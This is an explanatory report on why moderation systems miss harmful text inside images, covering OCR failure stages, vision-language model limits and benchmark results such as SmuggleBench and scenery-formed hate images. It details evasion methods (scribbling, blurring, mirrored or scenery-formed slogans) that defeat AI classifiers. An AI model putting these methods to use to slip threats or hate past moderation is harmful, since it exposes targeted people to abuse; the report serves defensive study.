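# Harmful text in images: why moderation systems miss it, and how commercial services and research models compare

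## How platforms screen text and images automatically

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing them or making them harder to see. Users upload far more than people could read, so large platforms leave most of the first screening to software, much of which handles either typed text or pictures. Harmful text in images, such as a threat, a hateful slogan or a fraudulent advertisement, reaches the platform as part of a picture. A person can read it at a glance, but a computer stores it as pixels rather than as a string of characters. A text filter cannot check it until another program converts the pixels into characters.

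### One post's path through the system

Suppose a user posts a photograph of a park with the typed caption "Nice day out". The image file itself contains a threat against a neighbour, written in white letters across the sky. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes the stages such a post commonly goes through. The British communications regulator wrote it after two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble.

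First the platform compares the file with databases of known forbidden material, which stops copies and near copies. The park photograph is new, so it passes, and other users can typically see it within seconds.

Platforms next use classifiers, programs that learn to sort items into categories from examples that people have labelled. A text classifier scores a string of characters for harm. Commercial versions typically combine a neural network with fixed rules. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the Chinese company Baidu uses a deep neural network and an extensive list of banned words. An image classifier scores a picture's pixels for nudity, violence and similar content, and can do so without reading any words. In the example, the text classifier receives "Nice day out" and returns a low score. The image classifier receives grass, trees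 and some white marks, and also returns a low score. The threat stays up even though each classifier scored its own input correctly.

Some platforms automatically remove a post when a classifier's confidence in a violation is high enough. Less certain cases wait for a human moderator, and the post may stay visible in the meantime, sometimes lower in other users' feeds. TikTok's *Content moderation* describes the same split for videos and says that TikTok reserves automatic removal for the clearest violations, such as nudity. The share of removals that are fully automated varies greatly with the kind of harm. According to Pinterest figures that Ofcom cites, fully automated tools accounted for 99% of the pins the company deactivated as spam in late 2022, and 3% of those it deactivated over self-harm.

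Human moderators generally see only what a classifier has flagged or a user has reported, so nobody reviews the park photograph until someone complains about it. Even then, the reviewer may have little context. Joshua Sklar, a former Facebook moderator, says in The Markup's *How automated content moderation works even when it doesn't work* (2024) that he could barely see anything beyond the single post he was reviewing, so he would not have been able to spot a slur spelled out over a series of images.

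Reliance on software is still growing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a gradual move to more advanced AI systems on Facebook and Instagram. Meta intends to switch only where the new systems have consistently beaten the old ones in testing, and to keep people in charge of the most complex decisions. The company reports early gains against scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but gives no figure for text inside images.

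### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The platform sets a threshold and treats any post that scores above it as harmful. Any threshold will produce some wrong decisions. A false positive is a harmless post that the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of all harmless posts that it flags. A miss is a harmful post that the system passes as safe, and the miss rate is the share of all harmful posts that it passes. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) points out that even the best detectors make both kinds of error.

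In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1.

| Threshold | Harmful posts caught | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 99 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 10% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 30 more harmful posts but also flags 475 more harmless ones. At 0.5, the false-positive rate is 5%, but fewer than one in six flagged posts is harmful because harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

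A platform that sends doubtful cases to people uses two thresholds. If it automatically removes every post scoring above 0.9 and has moderators review those between 0.5 and 0.9, the software takes down 80 posts, 20 of them wrongly. The moderators receive 505 posts, 30 of them harmful, and another ten harmful posts stay up without review by a moderator. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what moderators cost and on how the platform weighs wrongly silencing a user against exposing a user to a threat.

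No threshold can separate the park photograph from harmless ones, however. The image classifier might give it a score of 0.02, much like any other picture of a park, so a threshold low enough to catch it would catch all the others too. To catch it alone, the system has to extract the words from the image before it applies a threshold.

### Four ways of handling a picture that contains words

The cheapest design relies on an image classifier alone. Microsoft's *Community Sift Now Supports Optical Character Recognition (OCR)* (2024) warns that such a system will remove obviously offensive objects but will likely miss harmful text in or on an image. Microsoft was promoting an alternative, but the warning follows from the design, because a model trained to recognise weapons and bare skin can't be expected to respond to a sentence.

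To screen text inside an image, a platform can use optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds the writing and turns it into a string of characters. The platform then passes this transcript to a text classifier. This lets it reuse its existing classifier, list of banned words and thresholds. The platform can also combine the transcript with the caption. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) describes a pipeline for collecting memes that joins the OCR output from each picture to the text of the surrounding post, so that later steps work on both.

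OCR makes transcription errors, which pass to the text classifier. The classifier also never receives the picture, which may carry much of the meaning. In *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, Christopher describes a Facebook post from the day after the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections of November 2026. It showed a sniper taking aim from a rooftop, with the caption "Vote from the rooftops", a euphemism for taking up arms if voting fails. A text classifier that has not learned the euphemism would treat the caption as ordinary text about voting.

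A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in words, so it can in principle connect the slogan with the rifle. The platform gives it the whole post and asks whether anything in it breaks the rules. *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into perception, in which the model extracts content such as written characters from the pixels, and reasoning, in which it interprets that content and judges it safe or unsafe. The model may fail to read the words, or it may transcribe them but not recognise the threat. In both cases the platform receives a verdict of "safe", and it cannot tell which stage failed unless it also asked for a transcript.

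Many systems combine these methods, often to save money. *KidsNanny* (2026) presents a child-safety system in which an image classifier spends about 12 milliseconds on each picture. A slower stage, with OCR and a model that reasons about the transcript, runs only if the classifier finds the picture suspicious or ambiguous, or if the OCR module detects writing. Most pictures therefore cost little to check. But if a picture looks innocent and the module fails to detect its writing, the slower stage never reads it. *MemeTrace* (2026), a tool for tracing where memes come from, uses OCR to produce a transcript, then uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to correct errors and remove stray text such as watermarks.

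### Harmful text in pictures on real platforms

Most people who put words in pictures are not trying to hide anything. A meme is usually a picture with writing on it, and Microsoft cites an Instagram count of nearly a million posts mentioning "meme" shared on the platform each day in 2020. Some people who post harmful text as an image are evading a filter, while others are just using a popular format, and it is often hard to tell the two apart.

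Wang and colleagues collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram and the Chinese platforms Sina Weibo and Baidu Tieba. Three annotators judged whether each image was harmful and whether someone had deliberately altered it to get past moderation. By majority vote, 240 were both. The most common alteration was scribbling over the words, present in 46% of those images, followed by reversed reading order and blurring at about 15% each. Some of the material consisted of screenshots of text, which take no skill to make. The practice therefore existed on large platforms by 2023, but the sample can't be used to estimate how common it was, because Wang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 5,000 images.

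In April 2026, Li and colleagues published a test set of 1,700 images containing harmful text that people can read but models tend to miss. They generated 600 of the images and gathered the other 1,100 from online communities that were already making them. The gathered images include tiny, partly covered and handwritten text, and messages split across several parts of a picture. An image was included only if at least two of three annotators found its message legible.

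The best-documented cases of what happens after such a picture goes up come from the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions and can overrule them. The Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) concerns an Instagram meme from September 2020 in which a cartoon character's speech bubble held false claims about the Holocaust. Users reported it six times. Automated systems handled four of the reports, either finding no violation or closing the report under a policy meant to spare reviewers during the pandemic. Human reviewers handled the other two and also left the post up. Meta removed it only after the Board took the case. These failures can't all be blamed on the picture format, because four of the reports came before Meta had an explicit rule against Holocaust denial, and at least one person reviewed the meme after the rule came in and still left it up.

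The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) deals with three Facebook posts from the summer of 2024. One was a picture, probably AI-generated, of a giant man in a Union Jack shirt chasing smaller Muslim men. Text over the image gave the time and place of a protest in Newcastle, and the typed caption read only "Here we go again". Meta's automated tools found no violation when users reported the picture or when they appealed. The same tools also passed a typed post calling for people to smash mosques, so the failure does not seem to have been only about reading images. When Meta's staff reviewed the posts, they removed the typed one but defended the picture. The Board overruled them and traced part of the problem to guidance for reviewers that Meta had written mainly with text in mind. It asked for clear criteria for hateful imagery that accuses a whole group of serious crimes.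 Meta's reply, *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle*, lists the status of that request as "assessing feasibility".

In 2023, extremists began using a more elaborate method. Some image generators let users specify a shape that the picture must contain, so that a landscape or crowd forms letters when seen from a distance or at a small size. In *For the Lulz?*, Cauberghs (2023) found antisemitic slogans and Nazi symbols in such pictures on the message board 4chan, where users were urging each other to produce more. *Propaganda for Fun*, by the ADL, an American organisation that tracks antisemitism, dates the first of these threads to around September 2023 and documents similar images on Telegram, TikTok, Gab and X. In one, people crossing a stretch of water form the words "DEPORT THEM ALL". The method was also used offline in April 2024, when a white supremacist group rented three billboards near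 Detroit, one of which apparently showed Hitler's face in a mountain range. The rental company apologised and said the messages had been discreet enough to pass its filters.

Both accounts collect examples but don't count how many such pictures circulated or how many a platform caught. For 2025 and 2026, the reporting mostly covers a wider category. CyberWell's June 2026 report *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, for example, describes the rapid rise of such content across Meta's platforms, TikTok, X and YouTube.

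### Why platforms buy moderation, and what they can see of it

Building a good classifier takes specialist engineers and large amounts of labelled data, which Ofcom notes smaller companies may not be able to afford. Many instead use a moderation service, a commercial product that assesses whether the text or images a platform sends it are harmful. Some of these services are free. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) observes that OpenAI's is free within usage limits, which makes it attractive to small developers with no moderation system of their own. A platform may still have to pay to adapt the service to its own rules.

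Commercial moderation services report their results in different formats. OpenAI's service returns an overall yes or no, with a label and a confidence score for each category of harm. Amazon Rekognition returns labels from a three-level hierarchy, also with scores. Google Cloud SafeSearch rates five categories on a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". To compare the three, Alecci and colleagues had to convert the Amazon and Google results to safe or unsafe. They counted an Amazon result as unsafe if it included any label, and a Google result as unsafe if any category was rated "likely" or higher. Another buyer could reasonably choose a different threshold, so two platforms that use the same service can have different miss rates. A published miss rate therefore depends on the tester's threshold as well as the service.

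The buyer sees much less of how the service reaches its answer. OpenAI says its model is built on GPT-4o, while Amazon and Google disclose too little for outsiders to characterise theirs. The labels and scores do not include a transcript of any text in the image, so when an image containing text is marked safe, the buyer cannot tell whether the service read the words and judged them harmless or never read them.

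A seller can also withdraw a product. Perspective API, a text-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, will shut down on 31 December 2026 with no extensions, according to an industry guide on the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026).

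## How text is lost between OCR and the text classifier

A platform that runs its own OCR can inspect the transcript when a harmful word is missing from the final result. The software has to find the writing, cut it into lines, turn each line into characters, put the lines in order, split the resulting string into units that the text classifier accepts, and score those units. If the threat across the sky in the park photograph contains the word "strangle", an error at any of these steps can remove or change the word.

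### Finding the writing

*OCRia-nano-1* (2026) presents a small OCR system that runs on ordinary processors and follows the usual design. A neural network called a detector marks the pixels that seem to lie in the middle of a line of text. The software joins neighbouring marked pixels into patches, grows each patch into a box, then crops and straightens what the box contains. A second network, the recogniser, reads text only from these crops, so no later step can recover a threat that the detector missed.

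Letters in nearly the same colour as the sky, or broken up by branches or scribbles, may leave the detector with too few pixels to mark. Decorative lettering can blur the boundary between text and drawing, as do the rounded interlocking letters and ornamental stars on one poster in *GroundAnything* (2026), which presents a model that locates objects and text in pictures. Software can also find text where there is none. *RoMemes* (2024), which presents a collection of Romanian memes, reports that the free OCR engine Tesseract produced lines of random characters between the lines of real text.

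Text is also harder to detect in small pictures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PP-OCRv6*, tested the OCR system they had built at Baidu on 600 pictures at different sizes. They scored text detection by combining the share of real text regions found with the share of reported regions that were real. The largest detector scored 89.7 out of 100 at the original size and 76.3 when the pictures were about a third as wide.

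Even a box in the right place can lead to a wrong transcript if its edges are too tight or too loose. When Zhang and colleagues cropped the same lines with different margins, their largest recogniser gave the same transcript at every margin for only 75% of the lines, compared with 55% for the previous generation.

People are much less sensitive to such details. Someone who notices half a sentence looks for the other half, while a detector makes a single pass. Wang and colleagues, who describe 21 types of alteration, note that people ignore scribbles almost automatically and can imagine the missing part of a cropped letter. Mirrored text is an exception, because most people also need to flip the picture to read it.

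### Turning a line into characters

Older OCR engines cut each line into separate letters and classified them one at a time, so joined handwriting or a stroke through the text could make them cut in the wrong places. Many newer recognisers process the whole line at once. Zhang and colleagues' recogniser scales the crop to a fixed height and reduces it to a row of narrow vertical slices. For each slice, the network scores every character in its set, plus a "blank" for the gaps. The software then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so "s, s, blank, t, r, r, a" becomes "stra".

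Reading text in slices works well when letters stand side by side. If they overlap, or run vertically or in a circle, several letters can fall into the same slice. Blur can close the small gap between letters, so that "burn" is read as "bum". Letters in an unusual font differ from the shapes the recogniser learned.

Ye, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing WordArt-Oriented Scene Text Recognition* that many recognisers also lose text because they squeeze every crop into one fixed shape, which distorts tall or curved lettering. But keeping each crop's proportions raised their own model's accuracy on artistic lettering only from 87.9% to 88.6%. Adding two million artificial training examples raised it further, to 90.4%. The squeezing therefore seems to explain only a small part of the problem.

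A shortage of training examples probably explains more. *PP-OCRv5* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Baidu system trained on data in which fewer than one in 10,000 samples were artistic text. In Baidu's own test, the system correctly read 54% of the artistic samples and 87.5% of the printed English ones.

OCR engines differ widely in how well they read rotated text, which a person can read by turning the phone. On document text turned by 270 degrees, Cui and colleagues give error scores of 0.97 for Tesseract, 1.00 for the free engine EasyOCR and 0.14 for their own system. The score is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the transcript, adjusted for length, so 0 is perfect and 1 means that almost nothing is right. Sensitivity to blur and shadow also varies. In scanned clinical reports, *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025)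 found that Tesseract's errors rose with blur and shadow, while those of another engine, docTR, rose with rotation. PaddleOCR, the toolkit that contains Baidu's models, was largely unaffected by blur, shadow or rotation.

Some recognisers output a word one letter at a time, using the earlier letters to help choose the next. This helps with common words but can make them replace an unusual word with a familiar one. Zhang (2026), in *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?*, tested nine English recognisers that read 89–97% of words correctly on standard benchmarks. They scored 10 to 18 points lower on rare words with unusual letter combinations than on words of medium rarity. In one typical error, "VEICHLES" was read as "VEHICLES".

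In moderation, this tendency might repair a misspelt threat or replace a newly coined slur with an ordinary word. The recogniser's confidence score is little help in spotting such errors. Zhang found that models were more confident in their wrong answers on the rarest words than on words of medium frequency. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, raises a similar concern about OCR built on vision-language models. These models can substitute or add whole words that look plausible, while older engines mostly swap, drop or add characters.

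People also use context to work out unclear letters, but they can draw on the rest of the picture and the sentence. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) cites research showing that people can read fairly long words with scrambled letters, especially if the first and last letters stay in place, though it takes some effort.

### Putting the lines in order

The recogniser returns a separate transcript for each box, and the software has to join them. *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025), which covers judgments of the Italian Supreme Court, sorts the lines into Western reading order. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* joins each meme's recognised lines into one string, separated by line breaks.

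A fixed reading order suits court judgments better than memes. A meme might have two speech bubbles side by side, the left one with "I will strangle" above "my neighbour" and the right one with "What a lovely" above "day for a walk". A person reads one bubble and then the other. Software that reads strictly from left to right and top to bottom produces "I will strangle What a lovely my neighbour day for a walk".

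A list of banned words would still match "strangle" in this string, but a classifier that scores whole sentences can no longer link the threat to its target. A threat made entirely of ordinary words, such as "we know where you live", is even harder to detect, because only the word order makes it threatening. Writing the letters from right to left is worse still, since it can leave no recognisable words.

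### Splitting the transcript into tokens

Most modern text classifiers first split a string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a 2018 Google language model that underlies many text classifiers, keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) gives an example in which "boston" is a single token, but "bosfon", with one wrong letter, becomes three tokens, "bo", "sf" and "on".

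An OCR error that turns "strangle" into "strargle" can have the same effect. The classifier may have learned to give "strangle" a high score because the word appeared in many threats in its training data. The fragments of "strargle" appeared mostly in unrelated words and rarely in this combination, so the classifier is less likely to score them as harmful. *TokSuite* (2025) found that vocabularies that keep more words whole tend to be more vulnerable to single-character errors than those built from smaller pieces.

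The damage also depends on which word contains the error. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested a BERT model that classified short texts as positive or negative. One typo in the most informative word cut accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, compared with 86.1% for a typo in a random word and 91.7% for one in the least informative word.

Hate speech classifiers often depend on a few words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services rely disproportionately on words that name a group of people, and perform poorly on implicit hate speech that lacks them. If OCR garbles the group's name, these services may miss an explicit attack for the same reason.

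Spacing errors and stray characters may do more harm than wrong letters. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) trained and tested a classifier on deliberately altered Korean text. The classifier misclassified 35% of the texts with disturbed spacing or syllables and 36% of those with added symbols or emoji, compared with 29% of those with look-alike characters. The alterations came from people's writing habits rather than from OCR, but stray characters like those Tesseract added to the Romanian memes could cause similar errors.

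A list of banned words is even more fragile if it requires an exact match. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, note that rules and word lists handle spelling errors poorly. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025), a study of old American newspapers, notes that a person can recognise "slove" as a scanning error for "slave", but a word-counting method treats it as a new word.

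*When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) shows that exact matching can fail completely. Its question-answering system had to cite passages by their printed identifiers. When the researchers lowered the pages' resolution and put a stamp across them, Tesseract misread prefixes such as "b06:" as strings such as "0%:". The system's answer score fell from 0.825 to 0.244, and its score for citing evidence fell to zero.

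### How small losses multiply

A simple formula combines the main steps:

**Chance of a catch = chance that OCR finds the writing × chance that OCR reads the key word correctly × chance that the classifier flags the word**

If OCR reads each letter correctly with probability *p*, it reads an eight-letter word such as "strangle" correctly with probability *p*⁸. Suppose OCR finds the writing 95% of the time and the classifier flags the correctly spelt word 90% of the time. The system then catches the word with probability 0.95 × *p*⁸ × 0.90.

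| Accuracy per character | Eight-letter word correct | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 86% |
| 98% | 85% | 73% |
| 95% | 66% | 57% |
| 90% | 43% | 37% |
| 85% | 27% | 23% |

An OCR engine with 85% accuracy per character produces a transcript that a person could mostly follow, but the platform would miss more than three quarters of the threats. It would catch shorter words more often, with a 45% chance for a four-letter word at the same accuracy.

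These figures are illustrative. They assume that errors in different letters and at different steps are independent, and that the classifier needs the exact word.

### What recent OCR tests suggest

Good OCR engines belong near the top of the table when the text is clean. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) reports character error rates of 0.8% to 3.6% for several engines on Devanagari, the script used for Hindi.

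In *Beyond OCR Accuracy*, Vatsi, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) measured error rates of 42% and 46% on heavily blurred text for two OCR pipelines, even though they had trained both on blurred text. At these rates, the formula gives a catch rate of about 1%. The blur was strong enough that some of the text may also have been hard for people to read.

OCR results vary almost as widely across ordinary user uploads. *Self-Conditioned Positional HNSW for Overlap-Aware Retrieval in Chunked-Document RAG Systems* (2026) reports an audit of a document-search system in which the OCR output passed human review for 95% of clean chat screenshots, 60% of photographs of labels and receipts, and 45% of handwritten or blurry captures.

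Zhang and colleagues' test of PP-OCRv6 is especially useful because it gives separate scores for finding text and reading it. The last column below shows the formula's result for the largest model's scores, again assuming a 90% chance that the classifier flags the word.

| Kind of text (June 2026) | Score for finding | Accuracy in reading | Rough chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed English | 93.7 | 94.1% | 79% |
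| General scenes | 82.8 | 87.5% | 65% |
| Handwritten English | 84.0 | 67.8% | 51% |
| Artistic text | 69.0 | 71.2% | 44% |

The last column is only a rough guide. The score for finding text also penalises false boxes, so it is not strictly a probability, and the reading accuracy comes from Baidu's own samples rather than from eight-letter words. But the gap between printed and artistic text is large, and Ye and colleagues found a similar weakness with a different test. Of the models they tested, the best general vision-language model read 78.4% of their artistic images correctly, and the best vision-language model specialised for OCR read 81.5%.

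OCR is improving quickly. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) compares results on clean document pages with results on physically recaptured versions, such as photographs of the pages. OvisOCR3 scored 7.8 points lower on the recaptured pages, while its predecessor scored 15.0 points lower. The score covers formulas and tables as well as text, so it does not directly show how much harmful text a moderation system would catch.

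### Where the formula is too pessimistic

Letter errors often cluster. OCR may misread every letter in a badly blurred picture but read a sharp one perfectly. Suppose OCR reads 85% of pictures perfectly and gets nothing right in the rest. Its average accuracy per character is still 85%, but the catch rate is 73% instead of 23%.

Real engines can come close to this pattern. In the Devanagari test, DeepSeek-OCR had an average error rate of about 74% on blurred samples but a median of only 1.5%. It read most samples almost perfectly but failed badly on a few, where extra text can push the error rate above 100%. Such an average is therefore a poor guide to how many harmful pictures a platform would miss.

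The classifier may also recognise a misspelt word. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, found that two BERT-based models caught only 44% and 38% of the hateful cases with spaces between the letters. Google's Perspective API did substantially better on spelling variations. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) showed that Perspective had improved. In earlier research, doubling a letter in "idiot" had reduced a sentence's score from 0.84 to 0.20, but in 2022 the same misspelt sentence scored 0.88.

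General language models did better still. ChatGPT correctly judged all the hateful English cases with swapped letters, missing letters or added spaces in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). A model's design can also help. *CharacterBERT* (2020) presents a version of BERT that builds each word from its characters. On clean medical text, CharacterBERT and BERT scored within one point of each other, but when the researchers misspelt 40% of the words, CharacterBERT scored about five points higher.

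Suppose a classifier flags half of the eight-letter words that contain exactly one wrong letter. At 85% accuracy per character, 38% of the words have exactly one wrong letter, and the catch rate rises from 23% to 42%. At 98%, it rises from 73% to 79%. Tolerating misspellings helps most when OCR is mediocre, but it does not make up for all the errors. It also does not help when OCR misreads "burn" as "bum", because "bum" is a correctly spelt word.

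Most of these tests altered typed sentences that were otherwise intact, whereas OCR can damage several words at once. *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* (2021) found that pre-trained language models were not robust on transcripts from real OCR engines. Current models are newer and may well do better.

Finally, the surrounding words may reveal the threat even if OCR loses "strangle". In "I will str#ng1e you and bury you in the garden", the words "bury you" are still readable. Vatsi and colleagues found that their language model could sometimes use context to answer questions about badly transcribed pictures. But of their two pipelines, the one with fewer character errors answered only 43% of the questions correctly, compared with 57.5% for the other. They conclude that losing a key word or number does far more harm than small errors elsewhere.

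*Fast Search with Poor OCR* (2019) cites earlier work in which up to 40% noise did not harm text classification. That result may not apply to memes. A long document usually repeats the words that reveal its subject, so a classifier can miss some of them and still be right, but a meme may contain the decisive word only once.

Better transcripts cannot correct the classifier's own mistakes. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), text classifiers improved only marginally when human-corrected transcripts of speech replaced automatic ones. In the worked example, even if OCR perfectly read all the writing it found, the catch rate would still be 86%, because OCR sometimes fails to find the writing and the classifier sometimes passes a threat it received in full.

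## Why vision-language models miss text that people can read

A vision-language model can read text directly from an image's pixels, without a transcript from a separate OCR program. If one letter is blurred, it can use the rest of the scene to work out the word. But its way of processing images suits objects and scenery better than small, faint or very large letters.

### From pixels to patches and vectors

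Li and colleagues describe the usual design of a vision-language model, which has three parts. A vision encoder turns the pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). A small projection module converts the vectors into a form the language model can use. The language model combines the converted vectors with the question and writes the answer.

The encoder works on patches, small squares cut from the picture. CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI encoder that many open models reuse, has a version that scales every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. The encoder multiplies these by a grid of learned weights, *W*, and adds a second vector that records where the patch was:

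**patch vector = *W* × (588 pixel values) + position vector**

Over many layers, the encoder then mixes information between patches, so that an ear, a nose and some fur can together represent a dog. This mixing is called attention because the encoder calculates how much each patch should count towards every other. Many models also merge neighbouring vectors to save computing time. In the basic design, the language model receives only the final vectors, not the pixels.

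Small writing can become illegible when the picture is scaled down for the model. Suppose the park photograph is 2,240 pixels wide and the threat across the sky is in letters 30 pixels tall. Scaling the picture down to 224 pixels wide leaves the letters three pixels tall, too small to tell an "e" from an "o". Newer encoders accept larger pictures and can read smaller letters, but every extra patch requires more computation.

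Faint writing may survive the resizing but barely change the pixel values. If white letters cross a pale cloud, a patch containing part of a letter has almost the same 588 values as a patch of plain cloud, so the two vectors start out nearly identical.

Very large writing causes a different problem. When an image generator arranges trees to form a word, each letter may cover dozens of patches, and each patch shows only leaves. To recognize the letter, the encoder has to combine slight differences in brightness across all those patches, which the much stronger pattern of the leaves obscures.

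In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace part of the weakness to CLIP's training, which taught it to match 400 million web images with their captions. Most captions describe the main subject, so an encoder can do well at this task without representing a faint slogan in the background.

### Failing to read the words, and failing to see the harm

A model can read every word in an image and still label a threat as safe. Li and colleagues designed SmuggleBench, a set of 1,700 images whose text people can read, to distinguish this failure from a failure to read. They collected about a million candidate images from the open web, grouped them with clustering software, and had experts reduce the groups to nine types. Six types make the words hard to read, while the other three leave the words legible but bury or disguise them.

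Each model received the same prompt, with instructions to transcribe any text in the image and then label the image "Safe" or "Unsafe". This gives a miss rate and a text extraction rate, which is the share of images whose harmful words the model transcribed. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025 and since superseded.

| Type of image (published April 2026) | Images | GPT-5 missed | GPT-5 transcribed | Gemini missed | Gemini transcribed |
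|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny text | 200 | 98.0% | 18.2% | 80.0% | 40.2% |
| Partly covered text | 200 | 98.9% | 9.7% | 82.9% | 22.7% |
| Low contrast | 200 | 99.5% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 5.5% |
| Handwriting | 200 | 95.4% | 15.8% | 60.8% | 44.4% |
| Artistic or distorted letters | 200 | 100% | 11.1% | 91.0% | 21.1% |
| Words formed by scenery | 400 | 99.5% | 0.3% | 98.8% | 1.8% |
| Buried in other text | 100 | 98.0% | 42.3% | 84.0% | 62.6% |
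| Disguised as an everyday object | 100 | 99.0% | 58.0% | 87.0% | 72.0% |
| Split across the picture | 100 | 99.0% | 35.0% | 80.0% | 58.0% |
| Average of the nine types | | 98.6% | 21.6% | 84.5% | 36.5% |

The largest model in Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL family missed 90.4% on average, and a version with about a thirtieth as many parameters missed 91.9%, so size made little difference.

Gemini missed nearly the same share of the hard-to-read types (84.9%) as of the legible ones (83.7%), but for different reasons. It transcribed the harmful words in only 22.6% of the hard-to-read images, compared with 64.2% of the legible ones. It flagged only 16.3% of the legible images, so it must have transcribed the harmful words in at least 47.9% of them without flagging them. That is about three quarters of the legible images whose harmful words it transcribed.

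The same comparison looks worse for GPT-5. Averaged over the nine types, it transcribed the words in 21.6% of the images and flagged 1.4%, so it passed at least nine in ten of the texts it had read. If it treated the unread texts the same way, it would still miss more than 90% even if it could read them all. On handwriting, by contrast, Gemini transcribed 44.4% of the images and flagged 39.2%, so it might well have caught more if it had read more.

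A model can also flag an image without reading its text, for instance because the image looks like an attempt to hide something. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on such images, its miss rate fell far more than its text extraction rate rose.

### How the prompt and the images affect these figures

The two-step prompt may have helped the models read by telling them to look for text. It may also have tied the verdict to the transcript, making a model less likely to call an image unsafe after writing that it contains no text. Li and colleagues did not test a verdict-only prompt, so the size of either effect is unknown. A longer, more detailed prompt lowered the largest Qwen model's miss rate by about seven points.

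The prompt also told the models to focus on hate speech, pornography, violence and malicious redirection. An advertisement for illegal goods doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, so a model could transcribe one perfectly and reasonably answer "Safe". Li and colleagues don't break the harmful texts down by subject or report results for the same words in plain print, so some of what they count as reasoning failures could be disagreements about what the prompt covers. This might partly explain why GPT-5 judged so many texts safe after reading them.

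To calculate the text extraction rate, Li and colleagues count a response as a success if it contains every character of the harmful text, in any order. A long English transcript will often contain all the letters of "kill all" by accident, so the rates for text buried in other text may be too high. Accidental matches are less likely in Chinese, which has thousands of characters. The measure can also be too strict, because a transcript with one wrong character counts as a failure even if the threat is still obvious.

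The choice of images probably matters most. SmuggleBench contains only hard cases, and ordinary memes and screenshots would be easier. The averages also give each type of image equal weight, although the set has four times as many scenery images as puzzles. Counting every image equally would raise Gemini's miss rate from 84.5% to 86.3% and lower its text extraction rate from 36.5% to 27.5%. On a platform where most such posts are handwritten, the miss rate would be nearer 61%.

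Li and colleagues also ran a wider comparison of 28 models on about a tenth of the images. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest miss rate, at 82.4%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 83.2%. These averages are based on few images. The rates for text disguised as an everyday object are all multiples of one seventh, which implies that each model was tested on only seven such images.

### When the scenery forms the message

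Both models in the table transcribed almost none of the words formed by scenery. Qu and colleagues studied this type of image in detail, combining 62 hateful messages with 30 ordinary scenes, such as forests and deserts, to generate 1,860 pictures. Three annotators judged that 1,571 of them hid the message.

Only 604 of the 1,571 pictures in the set hide words, and the rest hide symbols such as swastikas. The annotators noticed 540 of the messages only after someone had blurred or shrunk the picture. People could see the words in the original version of 248 pictures.

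Qu and colleagues asked nine vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2, whether each picture was hateful. LLaVA-Next, an open research model, achieved the best result, using a prompt that told it how to look for hidden patterns. It flagged 10.2% of the hidden words and 9.0% of the hidden symbols. These figures may overstate how well it detects hidden hateful content, because it also flagged 9% of harmless pictures that hid a digit. When the researchers asked the models to say what was hidden, LLaVA-Next identified only 1.5% of the words.

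The models recognized most of the messages as hateful when they appeared plainly. Gemini 2 flagged 87% of the plain messages, but only 3% when scenery spelled them out. GPT-4o flagged every plain message, but Qu and colleagues had used GPT-4o to choose the messages, dropping any it did not classify as hateful.

Hidden digits tested recognition more directly, because identifying a 7 requires no knowledge of slurs and gives a model no reason to refuse. The best-performing model, Gemini 2, identified 9.5% of them. For this type of picture, then, most of the failure is in recognising the hidden content, before any assessment of harm.

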